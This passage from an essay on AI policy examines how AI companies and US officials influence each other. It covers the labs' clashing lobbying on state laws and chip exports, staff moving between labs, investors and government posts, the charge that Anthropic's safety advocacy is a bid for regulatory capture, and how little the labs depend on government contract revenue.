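AI companies disagree about the rules themselves, unlike Lockheed Martin and Boeing, which compete for contracts but both gain when Congress raises the defense budget. OpenAI's president and investors paid for advertisements against a candidate supported by a network that Anthropic backed. OpenAI wanted relief from state laws, while Anthropic endorsed California's and registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025).

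AI companies also disagree about selling chips to China. Anthropic wants strict export controls, arguing that the chips would help Chinese labs catch up. Nvidia, which loses sales under such controls, has lobbied to loosen them and publicly mocked Anthropic's stories of smuggling. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia had promised the month before to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so a company and a large investor in it may still lobby against each other.

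These disputes give legislators better information, since each side has a reason to point out what is wrong with the other's proposal. This supports the mutual-check view, but only where the companies' interests differ. Every lab wants power lines, building permits and quick approval for data centers. Nobody in the industry pays lobbyists to argue against these, and local residents have had to do so themselves.

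### People who move between labs, investors and government

Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 while staying at his investment firm. That November, The New York Times counted 708 technology investments he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. He had sold some of his largest holdings, and the White House had given him ethics waivers for others. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money. Less than two weeks after the Times report, Trump's order on state laws directed Sacks to help draft the preemption bill.

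Other officials also came from the technology industry. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. The firm's founders are Leading the Future's two largest individual donors. Kratsios had been an executive at Scale AI, which sells data services to AI labs and the military. In 2026 Trump appointed Andreessen, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang to a White House advisory council. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, accuses the White House of sparing Zuckerberg from testifying at a Senate hearing that July.

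In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another lab. They would advise the Army for about 120 hours a year and keep their jobs. Within days, the Pentagon announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. No public evidence links the two events, and the Army said it would keep the officers away from work that could benefit their employers. Still, executives who advise the Army on its needs learn things that their competitors' staff do not.

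Former officials have also joined AI companies. Paul Nakasone retired as director of the NSA in early 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the US AI Safety Institute when it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, joined Anthropic in 2025. Tarun Chhabra, who had handled technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council, also joined Anthropic. The company later added Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to a board that already included Reed Hastings, a major Democratic donor.

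Some of this movement is useful because people who have worked in a lab can follow technical arguments that other officials must take on trust, a problem the Bell Report warned about. In the arms industry, the revolving door mostly moved mid-ranking purchasing staff to contractors, according to GAO, whereas the best-known AI cases involve policymakers, several of whom came from investors. These individual cases do not show how common such moves are.

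### Is Anthropic's safety advocacy a bid for capture?

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the wave of state laws. Large companies can afford to comply with rules more easily than small ones. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat whom Earle quotes, made the same argument in 2026: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

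Amodei replied that the main duties in California's law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold Anthropic supported because it would protect startups. He added that tens of thousands of startups buy Anthropic's models, so hurting them would hurt the company. He said Anthropic would prefer a single national standard to differing state laws, but did not want to wait for Congress while the technology advanced.

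The exemption answers the charge about startups fairly well. The law's main burdens fall on companies like OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can easily afford to write safety reports, so the law would do little to keep them from competing with Anthropic. The charge is stronger against rules that require official approval before release, because a lab that already works with government testers knows what they want, while a new competitor or a developer of open models does not.

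Lewis's argument identifies a benefit but does not establish a motive. A company can sincerely believe that its technology is dangerous and still profit from rules that others find harder to follow. Leading the Future's donors would profit from weaker rules, so both camps have a financial interest in the outcome. Capture also requires a public body to serve the company. Anthropic's preferred candidate lost, the Pentagon excluded the company, and the Commerce Department took its newest models off the market. By the end of 2026, Anthropic had made little progress toward capturing the federal government, if that was its aim.

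### How much the labs depend on government money

Lockheed made 88 percent of its sales to the government in Melman's day. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so the agreement could have supplied no more than

$25 million ÷ $17 billion ≈ 0.15 percent of that quarter's revenue.

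At that rate, Anthropic earned the value of the whole agreement in just over a day. It also spent very little on lobbying for its size, about 0.02% of the $16.3 billion it earned in the first half of 2026.

The arms-industry model of reliance on one customer therefore fits Anthropic poorly. It fits xAI somewhat better, since xAI belongs to SpaceX, which launches satellites for the Pentagon and NASA. Government work may grow as agencies use more AI, but for now the labs do not depend on it.

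The labs depend more on the government's permission than on its money, however, so contract revenue is a poor measure of what officials can do to them. Anthropic estimated that the full federal ban would have cost it at least ten times the value of the Pentagon agreement, because it would have frightened private customers as well.

| What a lab needs | Who can grant or withhold it | Example |
|---|---|---|
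| Building permits | Local and state officials, sometimes voters | The ballot measures of November 2026 |
| Electricity | Utility regulators and federal energy officials | Anthropic's lobbying on energy infrastructure |
| Chips | Congress and the Commerce Department | The dispute over Nvidia's sales to China |
| Permission to sell abroad | The Commerce Department | The controls on Fable 5 |
| Limits on liability | Congress, state legislatures and courts | OpenAI's lobbying on copyright |
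| Freedom from punishment | The president and his cabinet | The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic |

Federal officials control only some of the decisions that affect AI companies. A county or its voters can grant or deny a lab a building permit regardless of the lab's relationship with the White House. But the president's officials can act much faster than Congress, a court or a county board. Trump issued his order on state laws nine months after OpenAI requested preemption, and the order did not repeal any of those laws. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 less than five hours after it received Lutnick's letter.

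The evidence supports the view that AI companies and government officials influence each other. The companies have gained access to the president, government posts for their investors and a sympathetic policy on state laws, but they have not been able to secure the support of Congress. Officials have used their control over particular products to obtain early access to models, as well as commitments that no legislature voted for. A lab that wants relief from such pressure has more reason to please a few officials than to persuade voters, and lobbying reports will show only part of that effort.

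The companies also have to worry about the new Democratic majority. Representative Greg Casar said before the election that his party would summon AI chief executives before Congress if it won the House.
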